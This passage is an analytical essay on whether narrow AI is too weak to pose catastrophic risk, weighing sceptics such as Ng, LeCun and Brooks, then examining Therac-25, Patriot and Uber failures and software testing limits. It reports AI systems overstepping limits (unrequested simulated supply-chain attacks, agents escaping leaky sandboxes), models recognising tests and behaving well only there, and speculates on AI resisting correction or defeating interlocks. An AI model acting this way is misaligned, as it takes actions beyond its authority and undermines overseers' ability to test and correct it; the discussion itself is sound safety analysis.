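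Waiting makes sense only if nobody can do useful work yet and there will be enough time later. The Mars comparison makes the second condition seem more certain than it is. A colony would fill up slowly, and its inhabitants could measure the crowding and respond as it developed. An AI that improved quickly or concealed its goals might give no such warning. Ng could be relaxed about this because he thought the problem was hundreds or even thousands of years away, which few researchers would now say. He was also less dismissive than the comparison suggests. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him as saying he has no objection to committees that study the question, as long as he doesn't have to join one.

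In May 2024 a departing OpenAI researcher called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, replied that this would first require "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. In remarks reproduced in the forum post *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, he compares AI safety to turbojet safety in 1920. He expects engineers to make AI safe by refining it repeatedly, as they did with cars and aeroplanes, and thinks that slight mistakes may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity.

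LeCun therefore assumes that early failures will be survivable, which is what Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about. He also assumes that people can't learn much about a machine's safety before they have its design. This is only partly true of his own example, the turbojet. Nobody could test one in 1920, because none ran until 1937, but research on how metals behave at high temperatures would have helped whoever built the first.

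Some sceptics, at one time including LeCun, have thought the risk deserved attention even though current systems were weak. Scott Alexander (2015), in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, quotes LeCun as saying that even a very unlikely and distant risk calls for thought and precautionary measures, though there was "quite a bit of time". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another well-known sceptic, thought that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some effort. Alexander concluded that sceptics and those more worried about the risk mostly agreed about how weak AI was, but disagreed about when to start preparing, largely because they differed on whether to expect a sudden jump in capability.

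Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from Ng's, that researchers should work on theory if there is nothing to test on. His dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in 2018, takes place in a world where people have aircraft but do not understand how objects move in space. A researcher called Beth worries that a rocket aimed at where the Moon appears in the sky will miss it. Her critic, Alfonso, would expect anyone doing safety research to test their fin designs with aeroplane engineers. Beth agrees that fins matter, but her problem is that even a stable rocket will not reach the Moon if nobody knows where to point it.

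Doing friendliness research first makes sense only if people can make real progress on the theory before the machine exists. Newton worked out how bodies move in space in the seventeenth century, long before anyone could send a rocket there, but he could check his theory against the Moon and the planets. Someone developing a theory of friendliness has no superintelligence to observe, and so has much less chance of noticing a mistake. MIRI's failure to complete its theory is some evidence that pure theory was harder than the rocket comparison implies, though it does not prove that the approach was hopeless.

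David McAllester, an AI researcher whom Alexander also quotes, suggests a middle course between waiting for a dangerous system and relying on theory alone. He expects the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide "an excellent test bed" for ideas about friendliness. His plan works only if there is a period when systems are general enough for researchers to learn from but still too weak to do serious damage, and if people recognise that period while they are in it.

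Bundy concludes that people should worry about machines that are too dumb. A diagnostic program may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was never built to recognise, and people may trust it anyway because they assume a machine that is brilliant at one thing must be sensible about others. He calls this a threat to individuals but not to humanity. His remedies include systems that detect when a task is outside their competence and warn the user.

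All of this is good advice whatever one thinks about superintelligence. Bundy's conclusion that people should *not* worry about smart machines also requires that concern about one problem takes attention from the other, and he does say that the focus on a remote threat is obscuring a real one. The economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar complaint in the *Washington Post* in 2021. They could be right, since researchers and politicians have limited time, but neither man measured the effect. The two kinds of work may also help each other. For example, a system that recognises the limits of its competence would be useful both in a hospital and in a laboratory building something much more powerful.

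Ng, Yudkowsky and Bundy all start from the premise that existing systems are weak, so pointing this out can't settle their dispute. They disagree about how much time there will be, how far theory can go without experiments, and whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another.

### Whether narrow and general intelligence lie on one scale

Much also depends on whether progress in narrow AI is progress towards general AI. If it is, each new success brings the dangerous system closer. If not, a program could become perfect at chess without getting any closer to the four abilities.

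Early AI researchers would get a program to do something simple and then treat this as the first step on a continuous path to human intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The monkey did get closer, but it could never have reached the Moon by climbing. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, lists this fallacy first.

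Bundy objects to a single scale of intelligence. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions and that AI systems occupy points unlike those of any animal, with very high skill in small areas and none elsewhere. LeCun goes further and denies that even people have general intelligence. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that human intelligence is specialised for what helped our species survive, which is why a 30-dollar gadget can beat us at chess. Yet he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, so it is possible to reject the scale and still expect human-level AI.

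The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) explains why people overestimate narrow systems. We infer broad competence from one performance, which usually works with people. When a stranger gives us clear directions, we reasonably assume that they can also tell us how to pay on the bus. Brooks imagines a program that correctly labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that would also know roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The labelling systems of 2017 had none of this knowledge and could only label more photographs.

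Brooks's warning also applies to an AI's failures, though sceptics rarely use it that way. We would not expect a person who couldn't follow a children's story to find a security flaw in an operating system, but when an AI fails at the first task, we can infer little about how it would do at the second. The house cat in LeCun's comparison understands the physical world better than a language model does, but it can't write a program or send an email. Ranking the two on a single scale of smartness assumes the general competence that Brooks says machines lack.

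After Alexander replied to Acemoglu, one of his readers, Eugene Norman, argued that climate change today is the same process as climate change in 2100, whereas nothing guarantees that narrow AI leads to superintelligence. Alexander defended continuity in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021). He called the distinction between narrow and general AI "a spook", meaning that it may be useful as terminology but confuses people who treat it as a real boundary.

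Alexander's argument depends on separating a learning method from what it produces. A formula that scores prisoners for parole is fully narrow because it can't be applied to anything else, such as chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing a game against itself an enormous number of times and correcting its mistakes. The same method produced a champion at Go, then at chess, then at the Japanese game shogi. It could not have learned to design rockets, because rocket design is not a game with a winner that a system can play against itself. The method was therefore neither fully narrow nor fully general, and Alexander expected later methods to cover more and more, from board games to video games to writing and eventually whole careers.

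He supported this by pointing out that human brains are remarkably similar to rat brains, only much bigger, which suggested to him that scaling up a working brain is enough to get human intelligence. AI might develop in a similar way, with people pointing better and better "blobs of learning-ability" at one subject after another. But he made an exception for motivation and attention, which he thought were the most likely to need a real breakthrough. Both are closely related to the ability to carry out long plans.

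Large language models have mostly borne out Alexander's view. AlphaZero's method was fairly general, but each player it produced specialized in one game. A trained language model is itself a generalist, and nobody had to add a separate component for general intelligence. Dreyfus's warning still applies, because a method can improve for years and then reach a limit, but it gives no way to predict where that limit is. The feared outcome also doesn't require a system to be good at everything. A system that was very bad at folding laundry could still have all four abilities.

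### The four abilities in systems of 2026

Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Language models now explain and write programs far longer than a page, and those that accept images can answer his essay's questions about the Frisbee. These systems are no longer narrow by his tests of general reasoning.

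Current systems are still uneven. LeCun says they do not come close to animals in their understanding of the physical world or ability to plan. He describes a "long tail" of questions that a model's later training did not include, where a system that had seemed amazingly smart suddenly produces nonsense. He also argues that a pure language model does not search for a good answer, because it only produces one word after another. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, which he considers a very primitive form of search.

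Even if LeCun is right about all of this, his argument gives little reassurance. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would need to handle software, money and messages, which language models handle best. Its weakness in the physical world would matter more if it had to maintain its own computers, because at present it would need people to do that.

The best-known measure of long plans comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It gives models tasks, records how long skilled people take to do them, and estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-4, released in 2023, this "time horizon" was under four minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable because it has too few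 tasks that long. The tasks are also mostly in software and tend to be tidier than ordinary work.

A 50% success rate on individual tasks is less impressive in a plan with many steps. If a plan needs ten tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing it is about 1 in 1,000. If the system can tell when a task has failed and can try each one up to three times, the chance rises to about 26%. These figures are illustrative, since real tasks are not independent, but much depends on whether the system notices its own failures and whether people notice them first and intervene.

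Evidence about a system's knowledge of its own situation is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. An AI would need this ability, among others, to hide its goals, but it does not take much understanding. Alexander mentions a simple laboratory system, from the researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of AI failures, that behaved well in its test environment and went back to its faults outside. So a model may recognise a test without having worked out what kind of system it is or who controls it.

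The means to resist correction have changed most, because developers have supplied many of them. An agent that can browse the web and run commands already has ways to affect other computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with the company's filters against cyberattacks switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack gets into a target by tampering with software that the target relies on. The percentages show that the ability exists, but they do not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the attacks were simulated and the usual safeguards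 were off.

Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's view that such incidents are "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

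He may well be right about the sandboxes, but this is a different defence from the one he gave in 2024. A chess program doesn't need a well-designed sandbox. If a system's safety depends on how well its sandbox is designed, the system is no longer too weak to need one. However, breaking out of a sandbox is not the same as resisting correction, and people could still shut those agents down. The international report had concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for a lasting loss of control, although they were improving in some of the relevant areas.

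### Current dissent

LeCun argues more broadly that the present approach will not lead to human-level AI. Speaking in Paris in September 2026, he called language models very limited and said they were not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He is working on an alternative in which a network learns to predict what will happen in a simplified description of the world that leaves out unpredictable details. If he is right, AI systems may stay well below human level for the next few years. But if his own designs succeed, human-level AI would arrive sooner, because they are meant to supply the understanding of the world and the planning that he says current systems lack.

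Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object for a different reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A system's power depends on the access people give it, and organisations usually adopt new technology over decades, especially where mistakes could cause serious harm. They would control AI with familiar measures such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, without relying on the model's goals.

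Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is a good one to anyone who treats intelligence as a kind of magic. Brooks also complains about this, saying that people who imagine a future AI often give it no limits, so that no argument could count against them. But the reply depends on people restricting access, and agents are useful largely because they can act without such restrictions. A company that requires approval for every command saves much less labour than it hoped.

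Brooks expects a long series of warnings before any machine wants to get rid of us. He writes that merely grumpy and annoying machines will come first, followed by more belligerent ones, and he expects people to adapt to each in turn. This is plausible if bad intentions grow gradually and show in behaviour, but a system that can recognise a test might seem pleasant until it had the means to resist.

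Forecasters, too, mostly expect human-level AI to take some time. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050, assuming such a system arrives this century. The institute's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had a median of 2047. But to count as human-level, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could acquire the four abilities well before it was better than a top tax lawyer, a top editor and a top architect, so these dates are not forecasts of when the feared outcome becomes possible.

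### Where the premise still holds

How far the premise holds now depends on the kind of system.

| System | General reasoning | Long plans | Knowledge of its situation | Means to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | None | Only within the game | None | None |
| Pedestrian detector | None | None | None | None |
| Chatbot without tools | Broad but uneven | Limited | Partial | Only through the people it talks to |
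| Agent with tools | Broad but uneven | Many hours of work in software | Partial | Some, depending on its access |

The premise still holds for chess programs, pedestrian detectors and most of the software in cars and hospitals. These systems lack general reasoning, and making them better at their tasks will not change that. The premise also holds for a chatbot without tools, but mainly because the chatbot can act only through people.

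Sceptics' usual argument that narrow systems are too weak to pose the risk no longer holds for the most capable agents, which have some of each ability that sceptics say they lack. Their unreliability over long plans and their dependence on computers that people control probably still protect people. This protection is a matter of degree, and developers are working hard to make the agents more reliable.

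The change greatly weakens Ng's reason for waiting, because researchers now have agents to study. Yudkowsky can no longer defend pure theory by saying there is nothing to test, although he can still doubt that tests on weak agents will apply to strong ones. Bundy's advice is the least affected, since hospitals and carmakers still use narrow systems whose mistakes can kill.

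## Deaths caused by bugs in simple and narrow systems

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its computer could not reason about anything outside its task, so it is a natural example for the argument from fatal bugs in weak systems. Two later cases are about as well documented. An American missile battery failed to fire at an incoming missile in 1991, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators worked out what each program did and what its makers had believed about it, so readers can check how much of the argument the deaths support.

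### The Therac-25

A machine of this type accelerates electrons into a narrow beam. To treat a shallow tumour, it uses magnets to spread the beam to a safe strength and sends the electrons straight into the patient. To treat a deeper one, it fires the electrons at a target that converts them to X-rays, and a filter evens out the X-rays. The filter absorbs so much that this mode needs a beam about 100 times as strong. A turntable rotates the equipment for each mode into place. If the strong beam comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient receives far too much radiation.

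The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped to build the Therac-20, which had independent circuits and mechanical locks, called interlocks, to prevent this. The Therac-20 could work without its computer, which was only a convenience. On the Therac-25, AECL left out many of the interlocks and relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that one person wrote this software over several years, building on the code of an older machine.

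When AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983, it assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the number. One operator testified that her instructors had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

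The first overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. A woman felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician he had burned her. He replied that this was not possible. The clinic's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. He asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it, and its engineers called back three days later and said it could not.

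In July, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was normal practice, and the same thing happened on each of five attempts. The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected one of the switches that reported the turntable's position. It changed the design and claimed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but admitted in its final report that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was probably responsible, which the new design would not have fixed.

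The claim itself caused harm. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn that December, the staff looked hard for an explanation and even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote to them that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault after a claimed safety improvement of five orders of magnitude.

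#### The data-entry error

In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to accept the other settings, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine's side listed this only as a "dose input 2" error. According to Leveson's later account, *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected to use such messages only during its own development work.

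The display also showed a dose of only 6 units of radiation out of the 202 she had requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it. Seeing this low reading, she pressed the key to proceed. The room's video monitor was unplugged and its audio monitor was broken, so she did not know that the patient was already getting up to find help. He received a second shock and died of complications five months later.

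The cause was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the timing of two processes. Several parts of the program took turns running and shared data in memory. When the operator entered "x", one part set the beam for X-rays and then adjusted a group of magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for corrections throughout this time, but a mistake in the code made it check only while it was setting the first magnet. If the operator changed the letter after that and finished within the eight seconds, this part missed the change. Another part detected it and moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine then had the strong beam for X-rays but the equipment for electrons, while the screen showed a correct prescription.

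AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. They suggested an electrical fault, but an outside firm found none. The clinic resumed treating patients on April 7. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then took the machine out of service and worked through the accident with the operator, who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed. They found that the error appeared only if someone edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him the edits had to be fast. A careful tester who typed slowly could have used the machine for years without finding the error.

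#### The counter that returned to zero

AECL first responded by telling clinics to remove the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts. Further repairs were still under discussion in January 1987, when a second Yakima patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended total of 86.

This accident had a different cause. The turntable had a third position, in which a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would fall. Before treatment, the program had to check that the turntable had left this position, but it made the check only if a stored number was not zero. While the machine was waiting, the program repeatedly added 1 to this number to keep it above zero.

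The program stored the number in a single byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 therefore returned it to 0, and the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator pressed the "set" button during one of these passes, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path. AECL corrected this by having the program store a fixed nonzero number instead of counting.

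Leveson and Turner attribute the deaths of three patients to the overdoses or their complications: the two men in Tyler and the second Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer. The Hamilton patient died of her cancer, but had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation. The woman in Marietta lost a breast and the use of her arm, and the first Yakima patient recovered with a minor disability.

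### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported another 97 wounded. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), then the US government's auditor, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

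To follow a missile, the software predicts where it will be when the radar next scans, using the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. It then processes only signals from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the prediction is too far off, the missile falls outside the gate and the system stops tracking it.

The clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. A binary computer can't store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write a third exactly as a decimal. The Patriot cut the number off to fit its 24-bit registers. autarkaw's *Round off errors and the Patriot missile* gives the stored value as 209,715 divided by 2,097,152. An exact tenth would need a numerator of 209,715.2, so the missing 0.2 made each tick too short by 0.2 ÷ 2,097,152, or about 0.0000000954 seconds. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million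 ticks, the error added up to 0.343 seconds.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances come from the GAO. At the speed it gives for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, the error after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, so the GAO must have assumed a faster missile in its calculations. By either figure, the Scud was well outside the gate.

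*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains why the clock error mattered. The program needed only the time between two radar pulses. If both readings had been slow by about a third of a second, subtracting one from the other would have cancelled nearly all of the error, leaving about a millionth of a second for pulses one second apart. But programmers had recently improved the software to cope with fast missiles, and they had added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The program was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the errors did not cancel.

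The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and to move every few hours, so a slow clock drift would not have mattered much. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place and ran for days. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on February 11 they sent the Americans measurements showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. American commanders had decided against recorders because they thought the devices might shut the system down.

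A Patriot can't track a Scud once the range gate has shifted by 50%. A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5 percentage points an hour, so the system would fail after about 20 hours. Army officials never worked this out, and they believed the Israelis were unusual in running a battery for so long. They corrected the software, and on February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

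The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but nobody can know whether firing would have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The Uber test car

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Engineers had written the rules for the Therac-25 and the Patriot by hand, but Uber's software also included components that had learned to recognise objects from examples. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

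The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
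| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore could not connect the detections it had labeled as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle into a single path across the road. The software was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

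Uber had limited how hard the car could brake and how suddenly it could start braking. By the time the software predicted a collision, the car could not avoid one within those limits. A car travelling at 45 miles per hour and braking within them stops in roughly 42 metres, which it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have been early enough.

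Uber's engineers also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car still could not avoid the collision within the limits after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to reduce the impact. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before the collision.

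The design depended on the operator, and she was looking down towards her phone. She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and Fortune (2019) reports that the unit had no formal safety plan. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

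The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. It also cited the state's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

This case is weaker evidence about learned systems than it first appears. The unstable classification came from the part that had learned to recognise objects, but people chose to make the software discard Herzberg's earlier positions and delay braking for one second, and to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Engineers could find and reverse those decisions, and Uber did. The company told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before impact. Like AECL's repairs, these changes address an accident that had already happened, and they do not show how the car would respond to the next unusual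 pedestrian.

### What a program controls

When the sceptic calls a program "weak", this can mean that it understands little or that it can do little harm, and the Therac-25 shows that these are different. Its software ran on a computer with 32K of memory and controlled a beam that could kill someone in less than a second. Deep Blue was a much more impressive program, but it could only produce chess moves.

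The Therac-20 is close to a controlled experiment. AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's code in the Therac-25, and after the Tyler accidents Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, checked whether his Therac-20 had the same error. He had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started on the machine, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped for months. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and Borger found that some of these corrections set off the same bug that had killed the patients in Tyler. On his machine, the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

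The same error was lethal in one machine and harmless in the other because of what the software could do without anything else stopping it, not because of how clever the software was. A program can also contribute to deaths without controlling whatever kills the victims. The Patriot's error at Dhahran mattered because soldiers were relying on the system for protection.

A system's intelligence also affects the harm it can do. The Therac-25 could do harm only in the ways its hardware allowed, and it could not search for others. A more capable system with the same controls might find uses for them that its designers had not considered.

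### Confidence, understanding and interlocks

AECL and Uber could both point to a record of ordinary operation. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first accident there, and Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. AECL's quality manager told users that the company had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

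Such a record can't justify the confidence that people placed in it. A machine that randomly overdoses one patient in 500 still has a 37% chance of treating 500 patients without an accident, and that overdose rate is far higher than AECL's figure of 1 in 100 billion. The patients are also not a random sample if the danger comes from an unusual situation, such as very fast typing. *Medical Devices* lists confusing reliability with safety among the causes of the accidents.

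Leveson and Turner conclude that removing individual bugs does not make a system safe. "There is always another software bug," they write. The history of the Therac-25 supports this. After AECL changed the switches, the data-entry error killed two men. After it disabled the up-arrow key, the counter returned to zero in Yakima, causing another overdose. While the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reviewing the repairs, it learned of two more software features that could expose patients to radiation unnecessarily.

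The final repairs included many software corrections, but also an independent sensor for the turntable and hardware that shut the machine down after a single excessive pulse. An FDA official wrote afterwards that he could not be certain the agency had found every software problem that might cause a wrong dose, but he was confident that the new safeguards would prevent another catastrophe.

The Therac-20 was safe in the same way. Nobody knew about its bug, so a full understanding of the program can't have protected its patients. Its designers understood the hazard, a strong beam with the wrong equipment in place, and added a barrier against it that did not depend on the software. For many narrow systems, adding such a barrier takes less work and is more reliable than trying to understand every line of code, although proof and testing can help too.

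A safety interlock works because the software does nothing to get around it. Leveson and Turner write that the Therac-25's software "lied" to its operators, with the word in quotation marks. The false reading came from overloaded sensors, and nothing in the machine tried to mislead Hager when he adjusted his own equipment and measured the dose. A system that understood what an interlock was for, and had a goal that the interlock obstructed, would be a different engineering problem.

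None of the three machines had any of the abilities an AI would need to resist correction. When regulators in the United States and Canada decided in February 1987 that clinics should stop routine treatment with the Therac-25, the only obstacles were human. An operator could take control of the Uber car by touching the brake, and the Patriot needed only a restart. The delays came from AECL's denials, Army officials' assumptions and the time it took to get new software to a war zone.

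The harm was also limited because there were only 11 Therac-25s, and each could injure only the patient on its table. These limits came from what people had connected the software to, not from its simplicity. A similar clock error in the automatic missile defence that Bundy opposed might have started a nuclear war.

The human behaviour in these cases is the part most likely to recur with stronger systems. According to Hager, AECL told him in March 1986 that it knew of no accidents in which a Therac-25 had given anyone too much radiation, although it had investigated the Hamilton case eight months earlier. A company with a much more capable product could be just as quick to trust a good record or a repair it had not properly tested. People died because of AECL's mistakes, but its machine was as easy to switch off after every accident as before. The case for settling friendliness first concerns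 a system that might be harder to switch off after it fails.

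## How far understanding a program can make it safe

People who cite fatal bugs usually conclude that someone should understand a program before others trust it with their lives. How much safer this makes the program depends on what kind of understanding is possible. Engineers get most of their confidence from testing, which doesn't require knowing how a program works inside.

### What testing can show

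Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, and each use is independent. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see *n* uses without a failure, they can rule out any failure rate that would have made that result very unlikely, say less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. So after 1,000 uses without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the program fails less than about 3 times in 1,000.

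A record of safe use is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. The Tyler clinic's 500 Therac-25 treatments without an accident ruled out, at 95% confidence, only overdose rates above about 1 in 170. This bound also applies only if future treatments resemble those 500.

Aircraft controls have to be far more reliable than this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examine what it would take to demonstrate such reliability by testing. If a machine fails once per billion hours, testers running one copy would wait about 114,000 years, on average, to see a failure. To be 95% confident that the machine fails no more often than that, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli's own example, one failure per billion ten-hour flights, is ten times stricter and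 would take over a million years to test on one machine. They note that testers can rarely afford more than ten machines this expensive.

A large fleet can collect the hours faster. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would reach three billion hours in about eight years. But the passengers would bear the risk during the test, and every software update would slightly change the program being tested.

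Testers can extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as they remove bugs, but this may not save time, because they still have to find the remaining bugs. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A curve fitted to these figures predicted that the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, because it would so rarely cause a failure.

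Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because different programmers find the same things difficult.

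A long test can easily miss this problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would think the system was about 300 times safer than it really was.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". A program may well be more reliable than its test record can show, but engineers can't identify such programs by testing alone and have to look at how they work inside.

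### Proving a few lines correct

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what it is supposed to do. The following program computes the absolute value of a whole number *x*, meaning its size without its sign:

    if x < 0, return −x
    otherwise, return x

The specification requires that the result never be negative and that it equal either *x* or −*x*. If *x* is below zero, the program returns −*x*, which is positive and one of the two permitted values. If *x* is zero or more, the program returns *x*, which also meets both requirements. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers all of them without anyone running the program.

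However, the proof assumes that numbers can be as large as necessary. Many programs store a whole number in 32 bits, which allows values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest value has no positive counterpart in this range, and negating it on a typical machine produces the same negative number. The program fails on one of about 4.3 billion inputs, and a million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it. A verification tool that correctly modelled 32-bit arithmetic would find the error, because the proof would fail for that value.

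The specification can also be wrong. If its author requires only that the result is never negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass, and the proof will be valid even though the program is useless.

### What verification has achieved

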